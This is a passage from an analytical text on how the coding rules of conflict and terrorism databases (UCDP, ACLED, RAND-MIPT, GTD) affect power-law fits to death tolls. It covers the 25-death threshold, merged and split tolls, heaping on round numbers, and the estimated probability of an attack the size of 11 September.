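The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised group used armed force against another group or against civilians and directly killed at least one person at a specific place and date. Each month the coders search newswires for words such as "killed", "wounded" and "massacre". They then look for more detail in local media, social media and reports by human rights organisations.

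The coders give every event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. An event enters the data if any of the three is at least one, so its best estimate can be zero. A fit to the best estimates has to leave such events out. When reports disagree and the coders can't tell which is more reliable, they use the lower figure as the best estimate (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*). The true number of deaths is therefore more likely to be above the best estimate than below it. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026, *The underreported death toll of wars*) surveyed the Uppsala coders to estimate how far the data undercount deaths.

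Undercounting changes alpha only if the proportion of deaths missed varies with the size of the clash. If coders entered every toll at 80% of its true value, the recorded sizes would follow a power law with the same alpha and a lower cutoff, because multiplying all sizes by a constant moves the line on a logarithmic graph sideways without changing its slope.

Vague wording in reports may have that effect. Since 2010 the coders have replaced vague words with fixed numbers: 3 deaths for "several", 24 for "dozens", 40 for "scores", 200 for "hundreds" and 2,000 for "thousands". These are close to the lowest numbers the words can mean. If reporters use such words mainly for large tolls, this practice reduces large tolls more than small ones and raises alpha. It also creates clusters of events at numbers such as 24, which an analyst who checks only multiples of ten would miss. In a conflict with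 400 events, a surplus of 11% of events at one number is enough to guarantee that the power law is rejected.

### Merged and divided tolls

Reports often give one death total for many clashes. Högbladh gives the example of a report of 120 people killed in two months of operations throughout Assam, in India. When coders can't separate the clashes, they enter the total as one summary record with a clarity code of 2. Incidents they can identify get a 1. If they can identify some of the clashes, they record those separately and subtract their deaths from the summary record.

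An analyst who overlooks the code treats two months of small clashes as one battle with 120 dead. If 1,000 clashes with at least 10 deaths each follow a power law with an alpha of 2.5, about 24 will have 120 deaths or more. Adding 30 summary records of 120 deaths each lowers the estimated alpha to 2.39, more than two standard errors below the true value. The KS distance is about 0.021, below the critical value of 0.034, so the fit would often pass the test with the wrong exponent.

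Removing the summary records avoids this error, but most of the clashes inside them were probably small, since a large battle usually gets its own report. The remaining data therefore have too few small events, which also lowers alpha. The clarity code is not fully reliable either. Coders assume that an entry with one place and one date is a single incident, and Högbladh warns that some dates are less precise than others, especially for 2002 and 2003, when the program reorganised its work.

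Uppsala also divides a toll when a report gives one figure for several places. Its software creates an event for each place and splits the deaths as evenly as possible. Suppose the 80 deaths in the largest of the five clashes came from an attack on four villages. The dataset would show four events with 20 deaths each, and alpha would rise from 2.40 to 2.87. Splitting tolls evenly also produces neighbouring events of the same size, but the test assumes that events are independent.

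Merging lowers alpha and splitting raises it, and which effect is larger depends on how reporters covered the conflict. For some countries and periods the coders have detailed daily reports, and for others only summaries for large areas. A difference in alpha between two wars may therefore be partly due to differences in press coverage.

### What the 25-death rule leaves out

Uppsala counts a "dyad", a pair of opponents such as a government and one rebel group, as active in a year if fighting between them caused at least 25 deaths. The previous edition of the codebook, Högbladh's *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (2025), gives the example of a government that fights two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in the fighting against each. Uppsala records no conflict, although 40 people died.

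Only versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the event data leave out every year in which a dyad had fewer than 25 deaths. Later versions include all of a dyad's events since 1989 if it reached 25 deaths in any one year. For example, the fighting between the government of Uganda and the rebel group UNRF II reached the threshold only in 1997, so the early versions list only the events of that year, while later ones also list those of 1996 and 1998.

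An analyst can still apply the old rule by accident. One column of the dataset shows whether the dyad was active in the year of the event, and keeping only the active years removes the same events that the early versions left out.

Under the old rule, an event with x deaths stays in the data only if x plus the dyad's other deaths that year, S, comes to at least 25. The share of events of size x that stay is

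g(x) = P(S ≥ 25 − x).

This share, g(x), rises with x and equals 1 from 25 deaths upward. The recorded sizes have a density proportional to x^(−alpha) × g(x), as under the rule of 1,000 deaths in twelve months for wars between states. From 25 deaths upward, this is the original power law. Among events with fewer than 25 deaths, smaller ones are missing more often than larger ones, so a fit with a cutoff below 25 gives too low an alpha.

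Suppose alpha is 2.5 from five deaths upward, and the dyad's other deaths in the year are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 49. An event then has a 60% chance of staying in the data if it has 5 deaths, 70% if it has 10, and 90% if it has 20. In a large sample, a fit from five deaths upward gives an alpha of 2.29. The KS distance is only 0.013, because the thinning is gradual, and a distance that small reaches the critical value only with about 7,000 events above the cutoff. The old rule could therefore bias the exponent in nearly every conflict without causing the power law to be rejected.

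A more abrupt loss is easier to detect. If the rule removed half of the events at every size below 25 deaths, the fit would give an alpha of 2.25 and a KS distance of 0.031, and the test would need only about 1,200 events above the cutoff to reject a true power law. Raising the cutoff to 25 solves the problem in both cases but discards most of the data, keeping only one recorded event in eight in the gradual case.

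The current rule distorts fits much less, because it removes no events from the dyads it includes. It can still affect a fit to a whole conflict with several rebel groups, since groups that never reached 25 deaths in a year are missing. Every missing event has fewer than 25 deaths, because an event with 25 or more would have qualified its dyad by itself. If the missing groups accounted for 5% of the events below 25 deaths, alpha would fall only from 2.50 to 2.48.

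The threshold also influences how hard the coders search. Högbladh writes that they make extra searches when a conflict is a few deaths short of counting as active. If these searches tend to end soon after the coders find the 25th death, that would explain why the smallest toll in each of González-Val's 22 years is exactly 25.

### Fits to 273 conflicts

The broadest test of power laws within conflicts is by Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars and terrorist campaigns*. They used version 17.2 of the Uppsala data, which covers 1989 to 2016 and has 135,181 events in 997 conflicts. They removed the summary records and then every conflict with fewer than 30 events, which left 272 conflicts with 105,685 events, or 78% of the original total. They counted the fighting in Afghanistan before and after the American-led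 invasion of 2001 as two conflicts, which made 273.

They fitted a power law to each conflict using the standard method. The median and mean alpha were both 2.5, and the middle 95% of the estimates lay between 1.6 and 4.0. An earlier version of the study, *David Versus Goliath* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2017), covered 202 conflicts in Africa and Asia up to 2014 and found a range of 1.5 to 4.1. The paper also reports separate fits for terrorist groups, with similar results.

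Much of this spread may come from small samples. If the true alpha is 2.5 and 50 events lie above the cutoff, 95% of estimates should fall between roughly 2.1 and 2.9. With ten events, the range is about 1.6 to 3.4, and the estimator's upward bias pushes it higher. Spagat and colleagues note that the unusual exponents tend to be the most uncertain. Angola's alpha, for example, was very high in an earlier study, 2.5 in the 2017 paper and 2.2 in the 2018 paper.

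Spagat and colleagues write that power laws fit most of the conflicts well but that some have very low p-values. They plot every conflict's p-value but don't state how many are 0.05 or less. If all 273 conflicts followed power laws and the records were perfect, about 14 would have p-values that low by chance. Without a count, a reader can't tell whether the test rejected more than that.

They do not regard low p-values as a serious worry, because a test with enough data will reject even a useful power law. This holds for a conflict with many thousands of events, but the average conflict in the study has 387, and the test uses only those above the cutoff. With 100 events, the test rejects the power law only if the KS distance reaches around 0.1, which means that the fitted and observed shares of events above some size differ by about 10 percentage points. That is a large misfit for a model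 meant to predict how many events exceed a given size.

Comparing the number of events in the rejected conflicts would test this argument. If the rejections come from tiny departures from a power law in large samples, they should be concentrated among the conflicts with the most events. Rejections in conflicts with few events would suggest another cause, such as heaping or a wrong model.

**The 25-death rule.** Spagat and colleagues say that the rule hardly matters for their results, because it excludes only minor conflicts that would probably have had too few events anyway. They are mostly right, because 30 fatal events in one year cause at least 30 deaths, so the rule can exclude a dyad with 30 such events only if they were spread over two or more years. The version of the data they used also covers all the years of each included dyad, so it doesn't leave out years with fewer than 25 deaths.

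The 25-death rule matters more for one of Spagat and colleagues' conclusions. In 50 of the 273 conflicts, no event killed more than 20 people, and 17 of these conflicts were still active in 2016. Spagat and colleagues warn the countries concerned to prepare for much larger events, because there seems to be no modern conflict that can produce only small ones. But the rule removes conflicts that stayed small in every year, and some of those may have been unable to produce large events. The 50 conflicts are also weak evidence either way, because a conflict that can produce large events can look much the same as one that cannot. If event sizes follow a power law from one death upward with an alpha of 2.5, the chance that none of 30 events kills more than 20 people is about 85%, and it is still 50% with 130 events.

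### A prediction contest with the lognormal

Spagat and colleagues also tested whether exponents from some conflicts could predict the mix of event sizes in others. In each of 1,000 rounds they fitted power laws to a random third of the conflicts and took the range of the middle 95% of the alphas. Under a power law, events of at least a given size are 2^(alpha − 1) times as common as events at least twice that size. Alphas from 2.0 to 3.5, for example, predict a ratio between 2 and 5.7. They counted how many of the remaining conflicts had ratios within the predicted range.

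The predictions worked better for mid-sized events than for very small or very large ones. The median success rate was above 80% for the ratio of events with at least 10 deaths to events with at least 20, and for the ratio of events with at least 20 deaths to events with at least 40. For most of the ratios, at least three quarters of the rounds had a success rate above 60%. The prediction intervals were wide. Based on all 273 conflicts, doubling the minimum size should divide the number of events by about 2.8, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.0.

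The power law and the lognormal were compared on how well they predicted the ratio of events with at least 10 deaths to events with at least 15. A prediction interval scored higher the closer its two ends were to the actual ratio, so a narrow interval around the right value scored highest. The power law scored higher than the lognormal and made about as many correct predictions.

This is good evidence that the power law is more useful for predicting events of moderate size, but much weaker evidence that it is the true distribution. The lognormal has two parameters to the power law's one, so its estimates vary more in small samples, and its intervals could be wider even if the events were lognormal. The comparison also provides little evidence about events with hundreds of deaths, where the two curves differ most. The sizes it uses, 10 and 15, are round numbers, and recording a toll of 9 as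 10 changes the ratio.

### Yemen and Syria in the ACLED data

The other large event database, ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), includes events with any number of deaths, including none. Its rules for dividing violence into events also differ from Uppsala's. Violence between the same opponents in the same place on the same day usually counts as one event, even if it included both a ground battle and artillery strikes. Deaths of civilians caught in a battle count toward the battle's total.

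If a report gives one toll for several days, ACLED's coders divide it equally among them. In an example from ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023), 12 deaths in three days of fighting become three events with 4 deaths each. Uppsala's coders can enter the same fighting as one event with a start and an end date. For battles that last several days, ACLED should therefore tend to have fewer large events and a higher alpha.

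The two projects also treat vague reports differently. ACLED codes "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100, half of Uppsala's numbers. It codes "tens" as 10. If a report mentions deaths but gives no number, its coders enter 3, or 10 if the circumstances suggest a high toll. For example, they enter 10 for a large Houthi attack on government forces in Yemen with an unknown number of deaths.

Abdou and Johnson used these data to estimate alpha for Yemen and Syria from 2023 to 2025. They kept events with at least one death, divided each conflict into periods at major events, and found values mostly between 2.5 and 3.5. They reported KS distances but no p-values. Eight of the nine distances are well above the critical value of about 1.09/√n, so the test would reject a power law in those periods. The ninth, 0.092, is just below its critical value of 0.100.

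Part of the misfit arises because Abdou and Johnson used the formula for continuous sizes. They reasoned that tolls are usually much larger than 1, but the recipe gave a cutoff of 1 or 2 deaths in four of the five Yemeni periods, and at such low cutoffs the formula greatly overestimates alpha. Their estimate determines the average logarithm of the tolls, and the last column of the table gives the alpha of the whole-number power law with the same average.

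| Period | Cutoff | Events above it | KS distance | Reported alpha | Alpha for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, January to February 2023 | 2 | 115 | 0.313 | 3.04 | 2.4 |
| Yemen, February 2023 to January 2025 | 6 | 286 | 0.178 | 3.27 | 2.9 |
| Yemen, January to April 2025 | 2 | 421 | 0.308 | 2.93 | 2.3 |
| Yemen, April to July 2025 | 2 | 236 | 0.296 | 2.48 | 2.1 |
| Yemen, from mid-July 2025 | 1 | 223 | 0.650 | 3.50 | 2.2 |
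| Syria, September to November 2024 | 4 | 124 | 0.209 | 2.91 | 2.6 |
| Syria, November 2024 to March 2025 | 11 | 118 | 0.092 | 2.89 | 2.7 |
| Syria, March to July 2025 | 13 | 112 | 0.165 | 2.59 | 2.5 |
| Syria, from mid-July 2025 | 5 | 130 | 0.277 | 3.50 | 3.0 |

Abdou and Johnson took the rise in Yemen's alpha from 2.48 to 3.50 after July 2025 as a sign that fighters had broken up into smaller groups, although they warned that the fit was poor and that their rolling 180-day estimates did not show the rise. After the correction, alpha rises only from 2.1 to 2.2, a difference hardly larger than its standard error. Syria's alpha still rises after the correction, but by less.

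Death counts being whole numbers does not explain all of the misfit. In the three Yemeni periods with a cutoff of 2, whole-number power laws with the corrected exponents would put 41% to 49% of events at exactly two deaths. The actual share is at most 31%, because the fitted curve starts from zero at the cutoff and the share therefore can't exceed the KS distance. Coding unknown tolls as 3 would lower the share of twos, but these placeholders would have to make up roughly a third of the records to explain the whole gap, so there may be other causes. Counting the threes and tens in the data would be a simple way to check for placeholders.

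Changes in ACLED's sources can also change alpha over time. ACLED (2025) announced in July that events from a new source had added at least 1,600 deaths to the record for Yemen. Recorded deaths in armed clashes rose by 90%. The new data did not yet cover October 2022 to December 2023, so an analyst who used them before ACLED filled the gap could easily mistake the difference in coverage for a change in the fighting.

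### From clashes to whole wars

Spagat and colleagues favour a power law with an alpha near 2.5 partly because a theory predicts it. In the fusion-fission model, which Johnson and others first published in 2005, fighters belong to clusters that sometimes merge in pairs and sometimes scatter when they sense danger. Over time, the number of clusters with s fighters becomes proportional to s^(−2.5). If a cluster kills people in proportion to its size, the death tolls of events follow the same law. Alpha falls towards 1.5 if large clusters are unusually robust and rises towards 3.5 if they are fragile.

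Because the model allows any alpha from 1.5 to 3.5, most of the estimates would fit it whatever mechanism produced them. The concentration of estimates around 2.5 is better evidence for the model. But an analyst who uses alpha to measure how fighters organise also has to rule out changes in how clashes were recorded, because merged reports lower alpha just as robust clusters would.

The exponents for whole wars are much lower, about 1.5 to 1.7. Abdou and Johnson write that the fusion-fission theory explains this distribution too. The two exponents are compatible, but adding up clashes is not enough to produce the lower one. If every war consisted of 1,000 clashes whose tolls followed a power law from one death upward with an alpha of 2.5, the average clash would kill 1.95 people and the average war about 1,950. Only about 0.07% of wars would kill more than 10,000 people, because that would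 almost always require a single enormous clash. If war sizes instead followed a power law with an alpha of 1.6 from 1,950 deaths upward, 37% would pass 10,000.

Wars must therefore differ from one another, and there are two simple ways to produce the lower exponent. The first is for the number of clashes per war to vary enormously. Since the average clash has a finite size, a war with N clashes kills about 1.95 × N people when N is large. The chance that a war kills at least t people is then about

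P(N ≥ t / 1.95).

If N follows a power law with an alpha of 1.6, so do the war totals. The simulations by Clauset, Walter and colleagues resemble this case because they reproduced the sizes of real wars by varying the wars' length and intensity, though they did not simulate individual clashes.

The second way is for alpha to vary between wars. The wars with the smallest alpha account for most of the very deadliest clashes, even if those wars are few. At an alpha of 1.6, the lower end of the range that Spagat and colleagues found, the deadliest of 1,000 clashes would typically kill tens of thousands of people. About seven of the 273 conflicts have an estimated alpha of 1.6 or less, although some of those estimates may be low only by chance.

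The first explanation is that the largest wars are so deadly because they have more clashes than other wars, and the second is that a few gigantic clashes cause most of their deaths. Event data can help to decide between them, because an analyst can compare the number of events in each conflict with the share of deaths in its largest event. But the result depends on how compilers divide the fighting into events. Merging clashes makes it look as if a few large ones caused most of a war's deaths, whereas splitting them makes the war look like a long series of small ones.

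## Terrorist attacks since 1968

Databases of terrorist attacks, like those of clashes, have one record per incident with its death toll. Most studies of terrorism, however, combine attacks by unrelated groups worldwide and fit a single power law to them. The compilers of the two databases that researchers have used most also changed how they gathered attacks in the late 1990s.

### Two databases and their breaks

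The early studies used a database that began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism*, RAND started it in 1972 and covered 1968 to 1997, mainly international attacks, in which the attackers and their target come from different countries. The National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) took over in 1998, and the records since then include many domestic attacks. By June 2006 the database listed more than 28,445 attacks, 9,101 of them deadly. Each record covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville.

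In *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*, LaFree and Dugan (2007) write that a major problem with the older databases is that they cover only international attacks. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) also includes domestic ones. It began as handwritten cards on which the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency, recorded attacks from 1970 to 1997. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, digitised the cards and extended the series to June 2020. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the series stops there because the project lost its funding.

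START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) requires an attack to be intentional, to involve violence or the threat of it, and to come from someone other than a state. It must also meet two of three further criteria:

- It has a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- The attackers want to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
- It falls outside legitimate warfare, for example because it targets civilians.

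Unlike the war data, the GTD has no minimum number of deaths for inclusion, but the way attacks were found changed over time. Pinkerton recorded attacks as they happened, while the data for 1998 to 2007 were mostly collected years later, when some news sources had disappeared. An attack with one death and one local report was the most likely to be missed, so alpha is probably too low for those years. From 2012, START used software to filter more than a million articles a day, which greatly increased the number of attacks found. If most of the extra attacks were small, alpha would have risen even if terrorism stayed the same.

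The year 1993 is missing because Pinkerton's cards for it were lost. A later search of news archives found only 15% of the estimated attacks, and START leaves the whole year out. Country totals in an old report imply about 4,950 attacks. Losing a complete year affects a fit little, because it removes large and small attacks alike. Keeping the 15% might have distorted the fit more, since the deadliest attacks were probably the easiest to find again. *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset* (Acosta and Ramos, 2017) provides a separate dataset for the missing year.

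When a source gives one toll for several attacks, START divides it among them, as Uppsala does. This used to leave fractional deaths in the data, which Clauset and Woodard (2013) used to reconstruct the original tolls in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. Since June 2017 START has entered only whole numbers, so analysts now have to identify divided tolls from notes in the records.

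### The fits of 2007 and 2009

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted a power law to the 9,101 deadly attacks in the RAND-MIPT data. For the 547 attacks above a cutoff of 12 deaths, they found an alpha of 2.38 ± 0.06 and a p-value of at least 0.94. They also reported that they could reject the lognormal.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the full procedure to the same 9,101 attacks in 2009. The cutoff was again 12 and alpha 2.4, but the p-value for the fit fell to 0.68. This is probably because the 2007 paper did not refit the curve to each synthetic sample, which makes p too high. The lognormal was also a plausible alternative again. It fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78).

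The recipe gave a tail of 547 attacks, with an uncertainty of 1,663. Clauset and Woodard's analysis of a later version of the data, with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007, helps explain why the uncertainty is so large. They resampled the attacks many times and chose a new cutoff each time. In 48% of the samples the cutoff was 9 or 10 deaths, and alpha averaged 2.40. In 15% it was 4 or 5 deaths, which keeps roughly three times as many attacks in the tail, and alpha averaged 2.21. They attribute the two groups to a slight curve in the data, which may come from combining different kinds of attack.

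The best cutoff in the later data is exactly 10 deaths, where heaping would distort the fit most. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with p = 0.40 on 994 attacks, so the KS distance must have been below the critical value of about 0.03. The share of attacks with exactly 10 deaths therefore can't be more than about three percentage points above the fitted law's prediction. Rounding to 10 seems to be a minor problem in the RAND-MIPT data.

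### A rejection in the Global Terrorism Database

The GTD gave a different result. Clauset and Woodard ran the recipe on its 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007 and found an alpha of 2.91 ± 0.22 above a cutoff of 39 deaths. The p-value was below 0.1, the recipe's threshold for rejecting the power law. They suggest the rejection may be due to the unusually large number of attacks with round tolls such as 10, 20, 100 and 200, which appear as small steps in the cumulative curve.

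The rejection of the power law for the GTD is one of the better candidates for a false rejection in real conflict data, since the RAND-MIPT data cover largely the same phenomenon and led to the opposite result. Heaping of death counts on round numbers could plausibly explain the difference. If the share of attacks with ten or more deaths is the same as in the RAND-MIPT data, the GTD has roughly 400 attacks above the cutoff of 39. About 40 surplus records at a single number, such as 50 or 100, would then guarantee a rejection, and several smaller heaps could have the same effect.

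But the two databases differ in scope as well as rounding. The GTD uses a broader definition that includes some genocidal and criminal killings, such as a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which is absent from the RAND-MIPT data. A mixture of terrorism and genocide may not follow a single power law. Logarithmic binning could help separate the explanations, because if the power law failed even in wide bins, rounding could not be the whole cause.

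### How likely was 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard mainly wanted to find out whether the attack on New York, with 2,749 deaths in the RAND-MIPT data, was an outlier. The next largest event in those data killed about 500 people.

A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed ten or more people between 1968 and 2007. With an alpha of 2.4, each had a chance of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.04%, of killing at least 2,749 people. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

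The full method also allows for uncertainty in the fit. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack and resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times. They fitted a tail to each sample, computed the chance of at least one attack as large as the one in New York, and averaged the results. They did this with a power law, a lognormal, and a stretched exponential, another heavy-tailed curve that eventually falls faster than any power law.

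| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff chosen anew in each sample | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, cutoff fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential, cutoff fixed at 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal, cutoff fixed at 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The attack is about three times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal, and the data are insufficient to choose between them. The estimated probability is nearly as sensitive to alpha. In the simple calculation, it is 49% with an alpha of 2.3 and 20% with an alpha of 2.5.

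The cutoff can matter even more. For attacks in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, the chance was 3% when the recipe chose the cutoff and 23% when Clauset and Woodard fixed it at ten deaths. In these countries, the frequency of attacks falls more slowly with size above ten deaths than below, so a curve fitted mostly to small attacks badly underestimates the number of large ones. A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense had a milder form of the same problem because it assumed one power law from a single death upward. It put the chance at 23%, but the same method gives 18% with corrected inputs. The method predicts that 4.0% of attacks kill ten or more people, while the actual share is 7.5%.

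In the GTD the estimate was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. The interval is wide because the resampled fits again fell into two groups, a smaller one with an alpha near 2.9 and a larger one with an alpha near 2.4. An attack that kills at least 39 people has a 0.03% chance of reaching 2,763 deaths, the GTD's figure for New York, if alpha is 2.9, and a 0.26% chance if it is 2.4.

Clauset and Woodard call an event statistically unlikely if its probability is below about 1%. None of their estimates is that low, so the conclusion that 11 September was not an outlier is well supported. The data don't support any particular percentage. The range of 11% to 35% in the main analysis covers only the differences between their central estimates, not the uncertainty in each one.

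### Pooling attacks that follow different power laws

In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier analysis of data up to 2004, Clauset and Young compared the G7 countries with the rest of the world. The exponent alpha was 1.71 ± 0.03 for attacks in the G7 and 2.5 ± 0.1 for attacks elsewhere. They measured the size of an attack by the number of people killed or injured, so the exponents don't apply to deaths alone.

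These exponents imply very different shares of large attacks. If alpha is 1.7, about 4% of attacks with at least 10 casualties have at least 1,000 (100^(−0.7)). If alpha is 2.5, the share is 0.1% (100^(−1.5)).

A list that contains both kinds of attack does not follow a power law, even if each kind does. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacks with at least 10 casualties follow the heavier law, about the same proportion as the G7's 8% share of all attacks in the study. The best single power law for the whole list, shown in the last column, has an alpha of 2.37.

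| Casualties | Attacks with alpha 1.7 | Attacks with alpha 2.5 | Total | Single power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 16 | 29 | 45 | 42 |
| 1,000 or more | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The heavier law accounts for 8% of the attacks at the start of the list and more than three quarters of those with at least 1,000 casualties. The combined curve therefore bends upward on a logarithmic graph, whereas a lognormal bends downward. Its slope corresponds to an alpha of 2.35 between 10 and 100 casualties and 1.8 between 1,000 and 10,000.

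The test would almost never reject the single power law for data from this mixture. The KS distance between the two is about 0.012, and the test needs around 7,000 attacks above the cutoff to reject at that distance. The fits to the RAND-MIPT data had 547 and 994. An analyst would therefore usually accept the single law and predict fewer than half as many attacks with at least 1,000 casualties as the mixture produces. With a larger database, the test could reject the single law even though each group of attacks follows a power law.

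The mixture in the table is an illustration, because the two fits in the study cover very different ranges, with the G7 fit starting at one casualty and the other at 86. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch repeated the comparison with data up to 2006 and the 30 OECD countries in place of the G7. Alpha was 2.02 ± 0.09 above 13 casualties in the OECD and 2.51 ± 0.07 above 47 elsewhere. The gap in alpha shrank from 0.8 to 0.5, but it is still more than four standard errors.

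### Could reporting explain the gap?

Alpha falls when compilers miss small attacks, so reporting could explain the gap only if they missed more of them in rich countries than in poor ones. The opposite seems more likely. The founder of the GTD writes in *Diplomatic Courier* that most information in the early databases came from wire services, especially Reuters, and newspapers such as *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. START also warns that the GTD records fewer attacks where good sources are scarce. Better reporting from poor countries would probably add small attacks there and widen the gap, although a fit that starts at 86 casualties would hardly change.

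The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that missing records explain it. If attacks in the G7 had an alpha of 2.5 and missing records lowered it to 1.7, an attack's chance of entering the database would have to be proportional to its casualties raised to the power 0.8. An attack with 100 casualties would then be 40 times as likely to be recorded as an attack with one. Even if compilers recorded every attack with 100 casualties, they would have missed more than 97% of those with a single casualty.

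Ordinary gaps in news coverage can't explain the difference in alpha between OECD and other countries, but a rule that leaves out domestic attacks might explain part of it. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted each two-year period separately and found that alpha was around 2 for the first 30 years and rose to about 2.5 once domestic attacks entered the data in 1998. That rise is as large as the difference between the two groups of countries. They suggest that the absence of domestic attacks may have made large attacks look more common before 1998. If attacks in rich countries come disproportionately from those years, the rule would explain some of the difference. Fitting each group separately before and after 1998 would test this.

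The GTD also missed attacks in rich countries. START later added 1,588 attacks from an archive on the conflict in Northern Ireland and 1,005 from a chronology of political violence in the United States. It made similar additions for Algeria, Sri Lanka and South Africa.

Clauset and Young doubted that reporting or database management mattered much. In their data, alpha for deaths was 1.92 before 1998 and 2.00 afterwards, a change of only 4%, and a smaller independent database gave similar results. But the fits for the two periods start at one and two deaths, and the later rise in alpha to 2.5 weakens the argument.

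Doubtful injury counts matter less. The largest G7 event is the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, with 5,012 casualties, a figure that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch consider far too high. Deleting the attack would raise the G7's alpha by less than 0.01, because the estimate depends on the logarithms of all 590 attacks. Real differences in targets, weapons or politics remain the best explanation for most of the gap, though the rule on domestic attacks may contribute.

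### Sixty organisations

Alongside their study of conflicts, Spagat and colleagues avoided pooling by fitting GTD data for each attacker separately. They kept deadly attacks that START classed as definitely terrorism and attributed to a known organisation with at least 30 attacks. Their data start in 1998 because START changed its coding procedures after 1997. This left 16,399 attacks by 60 organisations, an average of 273 each.

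As with the conflicts, the estimates of alpha cluster around 2.5, and the outlying ones tend to be uncertain. Spagat and colleagues again do not report how many p-values are 0.05 or less. Chance alone would produce about three among 60 organisations.

Splitting the data by organisation removes the bias that comes from mixing organisations with different exponents, but leaves far fewer attacks for each fit. If 7.5% of an organisation's attacks kill ten or more people, as in the RAND-MIPT data, an average organisation has about 20 such attacks. With a true alpha of 2.5 and a cutoff of ten deaths, estimates from 20 attacks average 2.58, with a standard deviation of 0.37. An organisation with only 30 attacks would have about two that large, so its fit would have to rely on attacks that killed only a few people.

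Heaping is also harder to detect in small samples. For a power law that starts at one death, a surplus of about 1% of attacks at a single death toll guarantees rejection in a pool of 16,399 attacks. For an organisation with 273 attacks, the surplus must be about 8%. The same rounding of tolls could therefore cause the pooled list to fail the test while nearly every organisation passes, and an analyst might wrongly blame the failure on pooling.

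A comparison with random groups would show which explanation is right. The analyst would shuffle the 16,399 attacks, split them into 60 groups of the same sizes as the real organisations, and fit a power law to each group. If the random groups passed as often as the real ones, small samples would explain the passes. If they failed more often, the organisations would really differ. Gerlach and Altmann did something similar with earthquakes.

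In 2007, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch divided attacks by weapon and found that the power-law fits had p-values above 0.9 for firearms, knives and fire, compared with 0.60 for explosives. But the fits for fire and knives used only 85 and 52 attacks, and samples that small usually pass the test. Dividing the data by weapon also raised the estimated chance of an attack the size of 11 September from 35% to 56%. Some of this increase may be a correction for pooling the weapons, but some probably comes from noise in the smaller samples, because underestimating alpha raises the estimated chance more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

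Splitting the data by organisation does not remove the breaks in data collection either, because START's changes of April 2008 and January 2012 fall within the years 1998 to 2016. Records of an organisation active mainly before 2008 come from a search made years later, while records of one active after 2012 come from a much wider search of the local press. Even if both attacked in the same way, the older one would probably have a lower alpha.

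The cluster around 2.5 also provides little evidence about groups that strike rarely and on a very large scale. Spagat and colleagues deliberately chose persistent groups because they were the most likely to resemble insurgencies, and a group that carried out one enormous attack and few others does not reach the 30-attack minimum.

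## Iraq and the American Indian war, where small clashes went unrecorded

A conflict database doesn't include clashes that nobody reported, so it can't be used alone to work out how many are missing. Several groups recorded the war in Iraq after 2003, so researchers could compare their lists to find events that one group had missed. For the wars between the United States and Native Americans from 1776 to 1890, two researchers assumed that engagement sizes follow a power law and used that to estimate how many skirmishes went unrecorded.

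### Three records of the war in Iraq

Iraq Body Count collects reports of civilian deaths in Iraq since the invasion of March 2003. According to *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* (Johnson, Spagat and colleagues, 2006), the project followed more than 30 online news sources and recorded an event, with a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths, if at least two of them had covered it. This rule makes small events more likely to be left out, because fewer journalists cover them.

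Some entries were monthly totals from morgues rather than single events. The project subtracted from these totals the deaths it had already listed and the number of murders that was normal before the war. One entry gives 26 deaths in Karbala for all of May 2003, though most of the people in such totals probably died one at a time.

The American military kept its own record in reports of "significant activities", or SIGACTS. WikiLeaks published a version covering 2004 to 2009 in October 2010. The WikiLeaks summary, which FAS quotes, lists 109,032 deaths: 66,081 civilians, 23,984 people labelled insurgents, 15,196 members of Iraqi government forces and 3,771 coalition troops. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that about 15,000 of the civilian deaths were previously unknown, and that most of these occurred in incidents that killed one to three people.

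Johnson and colleagues built a third list before the leak. They combined Iraq Body Count with iCasualties, which records coalition deaths, and ITERATE, a database of international terrorism, and matched entries to avoid counting events twice. They deleted 56 morgue totals, which together covered 8,236 deaths, and eight similar totals from the police. This left 3,333 events between May 2003, when the conventional phase of the war had ended, and October 2005.

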